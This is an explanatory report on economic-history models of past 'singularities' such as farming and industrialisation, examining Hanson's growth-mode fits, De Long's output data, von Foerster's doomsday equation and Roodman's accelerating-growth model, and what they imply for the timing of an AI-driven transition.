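# Past Technological Singularities and How Long They Took

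## What is meant by a past singularity and by its length

A technological singularity is a turning point after which technology changes human life faster than people can follow or foresee. Most writers who use the term expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause one in the future. A smaller number think singularities have already happened, and they usually cite the rise of humans, the change from foraging to farming, and the Industrial Revolution. If these were singularities, how long did they take, and can their lengths help predict how fast a change driven by AI would be?

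Several people who run technology companies now place the singularity in the present. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman to that effect, along with the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told investors that the world had entered it by 1 January 2026. Stripe's evidence was commercial, including a 50% rise in new sign-ups in a year. In a lecture at an International Monetary Fund meeting, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, instead pointed to AI systems working at the frontier of mathematics and biology, and expected the whole of science to speed up (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*). A jump in business formation and a jump in the pace of science are different events, and either could happen without the other, so anyone who wants to time a singularity has to say which kind they mean.

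### Three senses of the word

The use of "singularity" for technological change starts with the mathematician John von Neumann. Ulam (1958), in the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching an "essential singularity" past which human affairs could not go on as before. The statistician I. J. Good (1965) supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

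The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge joined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded" and treated superhuman intelligence as its essence. This report calls that the runaway sense. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to have been thinking of ordinary progress, which could have passed through a singularity before. Nothing in recorded history meets Vinge's condition. The nearest comparison Vinge could find was the rise of humankind, because animals adapt little faster than natural selection allows, while humans can run "what ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge also expected the coming singularity to be quicker than any technical revolution so far. If that argument is right, the durations of the farming and industrial revolutions are of little use in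 estimating how long it would take.

Even the runaway sense combines different claims. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three views: that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, that smarter minds will build still smarter ones, and that technology follows smooth, predictable curves. In their strong forms, these tend to contradict each other. For example, someone who uses a chart of computing power to forecast 2099 is predicting past the point where, on the first view, prediction fails. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2010), then at Oxford, counted nine meanings in the literature. He added that writers disagree on whether the singularity is an event or a process, and on whether it runs on the timescale of computers, human lives or history. Few if any writers defend the mathematical meaning, progress that becomes infinite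 at a finite date, as a literal forecast.

*Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes history as a series of long eras, each with a roughly steady growth rate, separated by abrupt switches to a much higher rate. Hanson calls these switches singularities. Singularities in this sense can be measured from growth rates, and they do not require machine intelligence or a failure of prediction.

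In a third sense, a singularity is an upheaval, a change in how people live so deep that the people after it would be strangers to the people before it. The best-known argument for a past singularity of this kind appears in a very short blog post.

### Shalizi's case for the long nineteenth century

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, argued that the singularity has already happened, that we call it the Industrial Revolution or the long nineteenth century, and that it was over by the end of 1918. He introduced this as a "semi-crank pet notion". The economist J. W. Mason, who had been drafting a similar post, endorsed the argument in *The Singularity Is Over*. The economic historian Brad DeLong (2013) also endorsed it, in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, and dated the rupture from 1776 to 1914. In DeLong's account, an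 economy before 1800 looked much the same at the end of a century as at the beginning, and a history had to cover perhaps 500 years for economic change to be in the foreground. After about 1750, economic change drove the history of single centuries.

Shalizi takes the six signs by which people expect to recognise a future singularity and checks them off against the nineteenth century. Shalizi does not apply them to farming, but it is worth doing so because Hanson treats farming and industry as two events of the same type.

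1. *Technology grows exponentially but unpredictably, so that long-range extrapolation defeats even geniuses.* Farming passes only on a scale of millennia. Nobody sowing the first wheat could have foreseen cities, but a farmer who expected the next generation to live like the last would nearly always have been right.
2. *Life changes in a massive and disorienting way, down to ecology, mentality and social organisation.* Farming passes. Hanson calls it more alien to human nature than hunting and gathering. Whether it disoriented any particular person depends on how long it took.
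3. *The old constraints of space and time fall away.* Farming fails. A field ties its owner to one place and to the seasons, more tightly than foraging did.
4. *People embrace a fusion with machines.* Farming fails, unless one lets domesticated plants and animals stand in for the machines.
5. *Vast, inhuman systems for processing information and exerting control appear.* Shalizi means markets and bureaucracies. Farming societies did eventually build states with tax lists and grain stores, but thousands of years after the first fields.
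6. *Those systems have an implacable drive to expand.* Farming passes in effect, if not in the letter. Farming communities grew so fast, on Hanson's account, that they soon held most of the world's people.

Farming therefore meets two items on Shalizi's list, fails two, and meets two more only over several thousand years. Counting upheavals by this list thus gives one clear past case, while counting jumps in growth gives at least two.

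A supporter of Vinge's view could object that the nineteenth century produced no superhuman minds, so whatever happened then was a different kind of thing. Shalizi's fifth item partly answers this objection. Markets and bureaucracies are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", yet they calculate without pause and treat people as disposable parts. How well this answers the objection depends on whether a system's intelligence matters or only its effects, and Shalizi does not argue the point. A more practical problem for measuring length is that the items on the list have no thresholds, so the list cannot show when the upheaval was half finished, or why 1918 is a better end date than 1950.

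### The proposed cases

Hanson's growth-rate version goes back to *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), first drafted a decade before the magazine article. The paper fitted estimates of world product over two million years with three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. The magazine article adds an earlier era, which it calls "very speculative", in which animal brains grew. It also suggests an era before that in which the universe grew, but that era is too remote from any economy to be useful here.

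| Proposed case | What changed | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain growth, from the first animals | Brains began to double in size at a steady pace | Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum |
| Rise of humans | Thought began to outpace natural selection; a foraging population began to grow | Vinge, as an analogy; Hanson, in IEEE Spectrum |
| Farming | Population began to grow some 250 times as fast | Hanson |
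| Industry | Output began to grow some 60 times as fast; daily life changed beyond recognition | Hanson; Shalizi, DeLong and Mason for the upheaval |

From here on, "past singularity" means a completed change after which the human economy or population grew many times faster than before. The shifts to farming and industry qualify if Hanson's figures are right. The rise of humans fits awkwardly because there was no earlier human economy to compare it with, and brain growth does not fit at all. The report still includes both because people use them as evidence.

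### Doubling times, and what was doubling

The doubling time of a quantity is the number of years it takes to double at its current growth rate. For steady growth it equals ln 2, about 0.693, divided by the rate. Hanson gives the farming era a doubling time of about 900 years, and 0.693 divided by 900 is 0.00077, or about 0.08% a year. The industrial era's 15 years works out at about 4.7% a year. (The formula itself gives 4.6%, because it assumes that growth compounds at every instant; 4.7% is the same growth counted once a year.)

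Over a 70-year lifetime, the world economy grows by about 5.5% at the farming rate and about 25-fold at the industrial rate. Growth was even slower in the foraging era. Hanson estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years, which means the four million people alive at the end of that era were increasing by about eleven a year worldwide.

The output figures for foragers and farmers are based on population. In Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, David Roodman credits Hanson as the first to study economic output over such a long period, where earlier analysts had used population. But nobody recorded output in 5000 BCE, so researchers infer it from population by assuming a Malthusian economy, in which extra output supports more people and income per person stays near subsistence.

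A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg sets out, makes the link between technology and population exact. Output is Y = Y₀(A × L)^(1−α), where A is the level of technology, L is the population, Y₀ is a constant, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that represents crowding. The larger α is, the less each extra worker adds. If income per person, Y/L, stays at subsistence, population must be proportional to A^((1−α)/α). If α is one third, the exponent is 2, so a 1% improvement in technology leads to roughly 2% more people, with no change in income per person. Population is therefore a rough measure of technology when income stays at subsistence.

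By Hanson's numbers, farming raised the growth rate about 250-fold, compared with 60-fold for industry. But in a Malthusian economy that growth took the form of more villages, and the people living through it need not have noticed any rise in living standards. The two transitions look similar on a chart of total output but affected individuals very differently, which is one reason farming rates highly as a jump in growth but only moderately on Shalizi's list.

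### Three ways to measure the length

Doubling time describes the speed of growth within an era. Transition length is the time between eras, and there are at least three ways to measure it.

One way to measure the length is to time the growth rate as it moves from its old level to its new one. This needs a series of output or population and a rule for where the move begins and ends, and the result depends heavily on the rule. Suppose an economy's growth rate rises from 0.08% a year to 4.7%. At 0.6%, it has risen nearly eightfold and has about another eightfold to go, so it is about halfway there in ratios but has covered only about a ninth of the distance in percentage points. The measure also assumes that there were two levels to move between. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, observes that the modern speed-up could reflect a new growth mode or simply continuous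 acceleration. If growth was accelerating all along, there were no such levels and the length is undefined.

A world growth rate can also mislead because it is an average weighted by size. Suppose one region produces a tenth of world output and grows at the industrial rate while everyone else stays at the farming rate. The world as a whole grows at about 0.5% a year. The fast region's share keeps rising, and after about 97 years it produces nine tenths of world output and the world is growing at more than 4% a year, even though no other region has changed its way of life. The same calculation for farmers among foragers, starting from a tenth of the population and again with nobody switching, gives about 5,700 years. Part of the reason the industrial transition looks so much shorter than the farming one on this measure may be that a faster-growing mode comes to dominate the average sooner.

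Another way to measure the length is to time the change in one place, such as a valley where people go from gathering food to growing it, or a country that goes from workshops to factories. DeLong dates the British Industrial Revolution from 1750 to 1870, which gives a length of 120 years by this measure.

The last measure is the time the change takes to spread across the world. By this measure, the industrial transition was still incomplete when DeLong wrote in 2013, more than 260 years after the start date for Britain. Only a tenth of the world's people then lived in countries with an average income above $20,000 a year, and many still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had.

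The length of a transition depends on the area being measured. If machines take over the work of one district within fifty years, and the last country to follow completes the same change 250 years later, the transition took fifty years in the district and three centuries in the world as a whole.

Disputes about dates often depend on whether a singularity ends when the rupture is over in the leading countries or when it has reached everywhere else. Shalizi's singularity ends in 1918 and DeLong's in 1914, yet DeLong also writes that the transformation is incomplete and will occupy the next two centuries. DeLong's two claims are consistent if 1914 is the first kind of ending and the later date is the second. Hanson's durations, a few millennia for farming and a few centuries for industry, are times for the growth rate to change. They measure something different from the years one country took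 to build its factories or one company took to adopt a new tool.

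## Models that describe history as a few jumps in the growth rate

Hanson's estimates of a few millennia for farming and a few centuries for industry come from curves fitted to a table of world output going back two million years. The estimates can't be more reliable than the guesses in that table.

### Where the output figures come from

Most of the table comes from Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which multiplied the human population by income per person at 56 dates. De Long took the populations from Michael Kremer and the incomes since 1820 from the economic historian Angus Maddison. No income figures existed for earlier dates, so De Long estimated them from population growth rates. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, the world's population had grown faster when incomes were higher, and each extra percentage point of annual population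 growth went with about $1,165 more income per person (in 1990 dollars). De Long assumed that the same relationship had held since the Stone Age, as it roughly would in a Malthusian economy.

Every output figure before 1820 is therefore calculated from a population figure with a formula. In De Long's preferred series, the average person lived on $89 a year in 1300 CE, slightly less than the $92 in one million BCE. De Long had no evidence that medieval people were poorer than early humans. The 1300 figure is low because Kremer's population estimate stays at 360 million from 1200 to 1300, and the formula equates zero growth with bare subsistence. De Long also printed a version with a constant $115 for every date before 1500. An ancient historian objected to this whole method in Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015), arguing that a good deal of historical evidence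 contradicts De Long's specific assumptions.

De Long also adjusted the modern end of the series to account for new goods. He estimates that about three quarters of world spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, a benefit that ordinary statistics leave out. He therefore multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by an extra factor of four, a choice the paper effectively acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7% of growth per year in the tables. With the adjustment, the world economy grew tenfold between 1950 and 2000 and doubled every 15 years, compared with sevenfold growth and a doubling about every 18 years without it. Hanson used the adjusted series, so the familiar 15-year doubling time depends partly on a judgement about how much new goods are worth.

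Hanson changed only the oldest figures. Kremer's three earliest population estimates, which De Long reused, came from a speculative 1960 article by Edward Deevey. Hanson replaced them with two more recent ones by geneticists and anthropologists: about 10,000 people in two million BCE, and about half a million at some time between one million and 500,000 BCE, which he entered at 750,000 BCE. The resulting series has 54 points, roughly two thirds of them before 1820.

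Those 54 points are based on far fewer than 54 measurements. The growth rate for the whole foraging era depends on three population figures: the two just mentioned and the four million people of 10,000 BCE. The genetic study used for the earliest figure could not reject steady exponential growth over that time, which is much weaker than finding that growth was steady. From 10,000 BCE until modern times, the main source is one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978), which Kremer had used. Some neighbouring dates repeat the same number, such as the 190 million people listed for 200, 350 and 400 CE.

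De Long found that most long-run population estimates agree, but warned that their agreement doesn't show they are correct. One estimate for about 5000 BCE is eight times the usual figure. Maddison's work on earlier centuries offers little independent support. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a background paper for the book *What We Owe the Future*, found that he also relied heavily on McEvedy and Jones for everything before 1500. It found no other attempt at a long-run history of world output that came close to best practice. When Equitable Growth reprinted De Long's 1998 paper in 2014, he added that it was time to update it.

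### Two ways of joining the modes

This section uses the May 2000 version of Hanson's paper. A notice at the top points to a substantially newer version from October 2000. The newer version's abstract describes the same two models, but its figures may differ a little from those below.

Hanson first modeled world output as a sum of exponential terms, each growing at its own fixed rate. The largest term at any date dominates the growth of the total. Four terms fitted well, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The second term became the largest in 4700 BCE, the third in 1730 and the fourth in 1903. The first, second and fourth terms look like hunting, farming and industry. Hanson could find no natural meaning for the 58-year term, which seemed to be there only because growth sped up more gradually after 1700 than a sum of two terms allows. Dropping it made the fit visibly worse.

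The version Hanson preferred has no 58-year mode. It joins an old mode x and a new mode y by a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The power a controls how sharp the switch is. If a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. As a rises, C comes closer to whichever of x and y is larger, and the economy switches more abruptly from one growth rate to the other. As a falls towards zero, the switch slows without limit. Hanson combined hunting with farming in this way, then combined the result with industry, and fitted both powers to the data.

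| Mode | Doubling time | Date it began to dominate | Power a of the switch into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | none fitted |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 0.094 |

Hanson thought the powers reflected how the ways of life interacted. Farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, so farming replaced hunting and the switch was sharp. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied machinery to farms. That switch was therefore slow, and in this model industry does not outweigh the older farming mode until 2020. On this account, the world economy was doubling every 15 years rather than every 6.3 because it was only about halfway through the switch.

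If much of the modern economy still belongs to the old mode, the new mode cannot simply be factories. Hanson looked for something that was already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the whole economy did, and suggested science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. The number of engineers in the United States had doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. Hanson thought this was only weak evidence that the new mode was a new way of spreading knowledge, through networks of specialists. That seems right, since anyone who searches many series for a given doubling time will usually find one that fits.

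### How good the fit is

Both models have eight adjustable numbers, counting their levels, rates and powers. Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version, compared with 10% for a simple hyperbola, the rival curve in which growth accelerates continuously.

These percentages cannot refer to world output itself. A steady exponential through De Long's figures for 3000 BCE and 1500 CE would put output in 1300 at about $50 billion, but De Long's figure is $32 billion. No smooth curve gets within 2% of data like that. The errors must be relative to the logarithm of output, where a miss by a third looks small. Hanson acknowledges unexplained swings lasting 500 to 1,500 years. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, was puzzled that the chart was flattest from classical Greece to the end of the Roman empire, usually considered a high point of ancient civilisation.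 The reply was that historians disagree about the population of that period. In De Long's table, output rose by 45% between 500 BCE and 500 CE, whereas a 909-year doubling time would have more than doubled it.

In a comment on Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman complained that people who fit curves to this history seldom measure the quality of fit systematically, and gave Hanson's paper as one example. The complaint matters here because the two models fit almost equally well but give very different lengths for the transitions.

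It is also unclear what the equations mean. Roodman (2020) pointed out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Hanson's model includes the forces behind every later revolution from the start. In the model, our ape-like ancestors already had an industrial term, growing at its industrial rate but too small to notice. If the 15-year term is run backwards from 1903, it shrinks to the output of one person living at subsistence by the early 1400s, and before that to a fraction of one person's output.

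Hanson's verbal explanation is more plausible than the equation. A new mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology before it can work, or a larger economy may have more chances to discover one by chance. Either way, the new mode would start at a threshold. But the equation includes neither explanation, so the fit does not test them.

### How long the fitted transitions last

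Hanson's paper gives the date when each growth mode took over, but not how long each transition took. The calculation below uses only Hanson's parameters but is not his.

Suppose the old mode x grows at rate g1 and the new mode y at rate g2. The growth rate of the combined economy is then a weighted average, (1 − w)g1 + w·g2, where the weight on the new mode is w = y^a / (x^a + y^a). Let the transition start when the growth rate has gone 10% of the way from g1 to g2, and end when it has gone 90%. At the start, w/(1 − w) is 1/9, and at the end it is 9, so it must rise 81-fold. Because this ratio equals (y/x)^a, it grows at the rate a(g2 − g1). The transition length, measured by the change in growth rate, is therefore

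T = ln 81 / (a(g2 − g1))

For farming, g2 − g1 is about 0.076% a year and a is 2.4, which gives a transition of about 2,400 years, from roughly 6060 to 3650 BCE. For industry, g2 − g1 is about 10.9% a year and a is 0.094, which gives a transition of about 430 years.

Those lengths agree with Hanson's figures of a few millennia and a few centuries. The 430 years of the industrial transition run from about 1806 to about 2234 in this model. More than two centuries of that are still to come, so about half of the length is a forecast. If world growth never reaches 10% a year, the transition will not have happened in the form Hanson fitted.

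With its doubling times and a equal to 1, the plain sum gives a farming transition of about 5,500 years. The rise from the farming rate to the 15-year rate, through the unexplained 58-year mode, takes about 265 years, from the 1690s to around 1960. The plain sum therefore makes farming's transition about 20 times as long as industry's, while the other model makes it about 6 times as long, and the two fit the data almost equally well. The data support the conclusion that the first transition took thousands of years and the second took hundreds, but not a more precise comparison.

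### The next mode

Hanson then asked what would happen if the pattern continued, treating each past speed-up as a sample of what the next could be. The CES model has three samples, all between about 150-fold and 240-fold. One of them compares the growth of the foraging population with the earlier growth of animal brains. Applied to a 6.3-year doubling time, the samples imply that the next growth mode would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this a "remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on using the preferred CES model. The plain sum, treated in the same way, gives doubling times of 0.05 years (under three weeks), 0.1 years, 1 year or 4 years.

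If the next mode doubles every 2.3 weeks, the formula for T gives a transition of about 3 years with industry's power and about 6 weeks with farming's. These transitions are short because, when the new rate is far above the old one, T is close to a fixed number of new doubling times, about 67 with industry's power and 2.6 with farming's. The length of the transition therefore depends mostly on the assumed doubling time and the choice of a.

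| Assumed doubling time of the next mode | Length with industry's power (0.094) | Length with farming's power (2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80 years | 3 years |
| 3 months | 18 years | 8 months |
| 1 month | 6 years | 12 weeks |
| 2.3 weeks | 3 years | 6 weeks |

None of these figures uses separate evidence about how quickly economies can reorganise. An economy that doubled every year would be growing faster than any in history, and with industry's power, reaching that rate would still take most of a lifetime.

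Hanson's paper illustrates the 2.3-week case with a new mode that first appears in 2041, raising that year's growth rate by 6% of its previous value. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it did in the two million years before.

In a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson gave the forecast in rounder numbers. He wrote that a transition like the last two would speed growth up by between 60 and 250 times, so that an economy now doubling in 15 years or so would double in "somewhere from a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of about three weeks to three months. A week to a month is roughly the result of starting from the CES model's 6.3 years, a figure Hanson never mentions in the article.

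The article also estimated that if the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of a noticeable departure from normal fluctuations, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. A change like the one to farming would be more sudden. The formula gives a similar figure of 3.1 years for the economy to go from growing 6% faster than its old rate to doubling every year, using the Industrial Revolution's value for the power and a 2.3-week doubling time. That is a short warning, and the estimate depends on every assumption behind that doubling time.

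### The model against the record

Hanson tested the models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and predicting how much the world economy would grow by 2000. It grew 37-fold. The plain sum predicted 35-fold growth, and the preferred CES version predicted 22-fold. Hanson traced the shortfall to timing, because the fit to the shorter data had industry taking over in about 2060 instead of 2020, although industry's estimated doubling time barely changed (6.4 years against 6.3). Hanson concluded that these models are better at estimating growth rates than dates.

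That is a fair reading, but the test is weak. De Long's table has only three dates between 1820 and 1900, so the forecast used very little data with measured incomes. The 37-fold rise also includes the allowance for new goods. Without it, De Long's figures show the economy growing about 19-fold over the century. Both the forecasts and the outcome include a steady upward adjustment that De Long chose by judgement, so a model fitted to that adjustment in one century will tend to get credit for predicting it in the next.

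The years since 2000 are a better test, because Hanson could not have fitted the model to them. According to the CES model, the world economy should have been growing at about 5.5% a year around 2020, halfway between the farming and industrial rates, and should have expanded 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. Roodman finds that it doubled, which is 3.7% a year. Growth has not picked up since. Hou Xintong (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) puts it at 3.5% for 2025. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the fund's forecast for 2026 as 3.1%, compared with nearly 6% in the model.

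Official statistics leave out De Long's allowance for new goods, so the comparison is slightly unfair to Hanson. If we carry the allowance forward at its old rate, the economy grew about 2.3-fold from 2000 to 2019. The CES model is still well off, while the plain sum is almost right, implying 2.4-fold growth. On both tests, the plain sum, which Hanson set aside, has done better than the CES model, which produced the forecast of a doubling every two weeks.

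The data had already begun to diverge from the CES curve. De Long's preferred series grows at about 5.7% a year in the 1960s and 4.0% in the 1990s, while the curve rises from about 4% to nearly 5% over the same decades. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which used De Long's figures without the new-goods allowance, likewise found that growth had been slowing rather than accelerating over the last 50 years. A temporary slowdown would not be unusual within a long transition, and Hanson's model leaves swings of several centuries unexplained. But a model in which the transition to industry is only half complete needs the growth rate to start rising again at some point, and by 2026 it had not.

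The forecast dates have been no more reliable. In the CES model, if industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming had contributed, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Both dates had passed before the paper came out. Hanson explained that industry had already added more doublings than either earlier mode. Counting only the doublings of each mode while it was dominant moved the dates to 2067 and 2075. The plain sum gave 1963, 2032 and 2066. In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson counted nine doublings for hunting, seven for farming and ten so far for industry, and wrote that the world seemed "already overdue for another transition". A comparison with the 16 doublings of brain size gave a date of about 2075. With two or three cases and several ways to count, the method can produce almost any date in the twenty-first century, and a missed date is only weak evidence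 against the others.

### Hanson's other forecasts

Hanson's forecast has changed over time. The first public notice, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, gave a doubling time of one month to four years, to begin within about 50 years. In the text of May 2000, Hanson narrowed this to weeks and called a dramatic change within the century likely. Hanson is more cautious in the abstract of the later version, where the history ["weakly suggests"] a new mode with a doubling time he put in days, not years.

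Hanson wrote on the blog that the opening sentence of the 2008 article, by contrast, was bolder in print than in the draft, with "I expect" where the draft had said only that such a change "may" come.

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, reached a slower result by starting from the supply of and demand for investment instead of from a curve. He argued that because people discount the future, returns on investment stay modest until the world is saving nearly everything it usefully can, and only then can growth become very fast. He estimated that the relevant savings measure had risen from 13% in 1750 to 68% in 1995 and would approach 100% around 2150. A single technology could bring that date forward only by raising the return on the worst project still funded anywhere in the world, and Hanson doubted that any one technology could do that quickly.

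In the most recent of these statements, and one of the mildest, Overcoming Bias' *AI Risk Again* (2023), Hanson expected a transition some time in the next few centuries, lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* puts the change within a century or so and gives it five years, with output then doubling every month or faster. The formula suggests why the two lengths differ: a longer doubling time after the transition goes with a longer transition. With industry's power, a doubling time of one month goes with a transition of about 6 years, and a doubling time of two months with one of about 12.

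Critics have asked why the pattern should continue. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky sees no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular sequence, but accepts Hanson's extrapolation as a reasonable best guess if they do. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* asks what rule of inference justifies extending the trend. A commenter there, evidently Hanson, replied that the critic had offered no other basis for estimating the rates.

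Hanson has also proposed testing his model against the distant past. According to *Testing My Growth Model*, growth should have accelerated smoothly from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. A sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago would count against the model. Overcoming Bias cites finds that seem to favour gradual change, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than archaeologists had thought and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites.

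The model fitted in 2000 does not make this prediction. In that model, farming's power of 2.4 puts most of the acceleration within about 2,400 years, and growth is still only twice the foraging rate in about 7900 BCE. To spread the change over tens of thousands of years, the switch to farming would need to be as gradual as the switch to industry. With industry's power of 0.094, the farming transition lasts about 62,000 years. If the archaeological finds show such a slow build-up, they support the general idea of growth modes but contradict the sharp farming transition in Hanson's fit, and therefore the six-week version of the next transition.

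## Models that describe history as one accelerating curve

Hanson assumes separate growth modes and uses his models to look for the switches between them. A rival family of models describes history as a single curve, with growth speeding up for as long as there have been people. The farming and industrial revolutions are then names for two stretches of that curve, and if these models are right, there were no past singularities to time.

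### Why acceleration leads to infinity

A quantity that grows exponentially has a fixed growth rate. Suppose instead that the growth rate g rises with the size y of the thing that is growing:

g = s·y^B

Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly size speeds up growth. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, doubling the size doubles the growth rate.

To see where this leads, take B = 0.5 and a growth rate of 2% a year. After a year y is 2% larger, so the growth rate is about 1% higher than it was, at 2.02%. The reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, has gone from 50 to about 49.5. It has fallen by 0.5, which is B, and the calculus shows that it falls by B every year, whatever the growth rate. A number that falls by the same amount every year reaches zero on a definite date, and when 1/g is zero, growth is infinite. The time left is

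T = 1/(B·g)

This is hyperbolic growth. Any B above zero produces it. A smaller B only puts the date further off.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best-known date from this equation, which has just passed, comes from *Doomsday* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960). *Doomsday* fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1958. The three researchers, from an electrical engineering department in Illinois, argued that human population growth should speed up as numbers rise, because people communicate and can form coalitions, and larger coalitions do better against nature. Biologists, in contrast, usually assume that crowding slows population growth, as it does with fruit flies in a milk bottle.

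The fit gave a B of almost exactly 1 and an infinite population in 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, which puts the central date on Friday, 13 November 2026. The exact date was a joke. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). Roodman suspects that the team chose the date informally and then fitted the other numbers around it, since nobody knows how they could have done the full calculation with the tools of 1960.

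Still, the curve matched the estimates to within about 7%. The paper added that Charlemagne, with the evidence available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. It also pointed out that the curve, extended backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

World population is now about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Under the formula, population passes that figure in 2004 and reaches about 27 billion in 2020. Shendruk calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026) that, under the formula, population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

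Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, so the acceleration ended within a decade of the paper. But Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* found that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The formula predicted growth of only 1.7% in 1968. Actual growth was faster, and the lead it built up hid the slowdown for a quarter of a century. Anyone who checks an accelerating curve against the size of a population or an economy, and not against its growth rate, will learn very late that it has stopped working.

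As the date approached, *Science*, which had published the original paper, ran a reassessment by Javier Birchenall titled *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark*. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Birchenall credited the paper's modelling and early successes and noted its final failure, but missed the irony. Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says von Foerster never expected a doomsday and wanted to show that past trends stop predicting a system that can regulate itself. Cohen criticises von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would bring families down to just over two children. Roodman gives the world average as 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late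 2010s.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a mechanism in mind but no economic theory to support it. Michael Kremer, whose population figures De Long reused, supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Kremer's model makes two assumptions. The first is that each person has some chance of inventing something everyone can use, so technology improves faster when there are more people. The second is that the economy is Malthusian, so population rises with technology. If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, then the growth rate of population is too, which gives the doomsday equation with B equal to 1.

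Kremer tested this on a population series going back a million years. Roodman reports that the estimate of B for the years up to 1960 was 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

If growth comes from shared ideas, a group that is cut off should fall behind, and a small one should fall furthest. Plain exponential growth does not imply this, because two groups that each grow at 1% a year also grow at 1% together, whether or not they ever meet. Kremer found a natural experiment in the end of the last ice age, when rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. By about 1500, when ships began to reconnect the world, the order of these places by technology and population density matched their order by size. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, and the people on Flinders Island had died out.

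This is good evidence that population size and contact matter, though there are only five cases. Larger landmasses also have more wild species to domesticate, and a continent's shape can affect how easily crops and techniques spread. The ranking also doesn't show whether growth rose smoothly within each region, which is the question here. Roodman considered fitting the regions separately but gave up because the figures for the Americas before European contact were too few and too uncertain, and Eurasia's figures dominate the world total anyway.

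### Roodman's model

Population stopped being a good measure of the world's capacity to invent once people began to have fewer children as they grew richer, so Roodman used world output instead, in a paper written in 2020 and posted as a preprint in May 2026. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when four million people lived on $400 a year each, and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. It leaves out De Long's formula for early incomes and the extra allowance for new goods.

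A simple example in Coefficient Giving's version of the work shows why growth accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. It invests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, like adding a second copy of the economy, and doubling technology doubles output again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input rises by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. This triples every input, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Standard growth models avoid this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate set outside the model. If output feeds back into technology as it does into the other inputs, steady growth is almost impossible to get.

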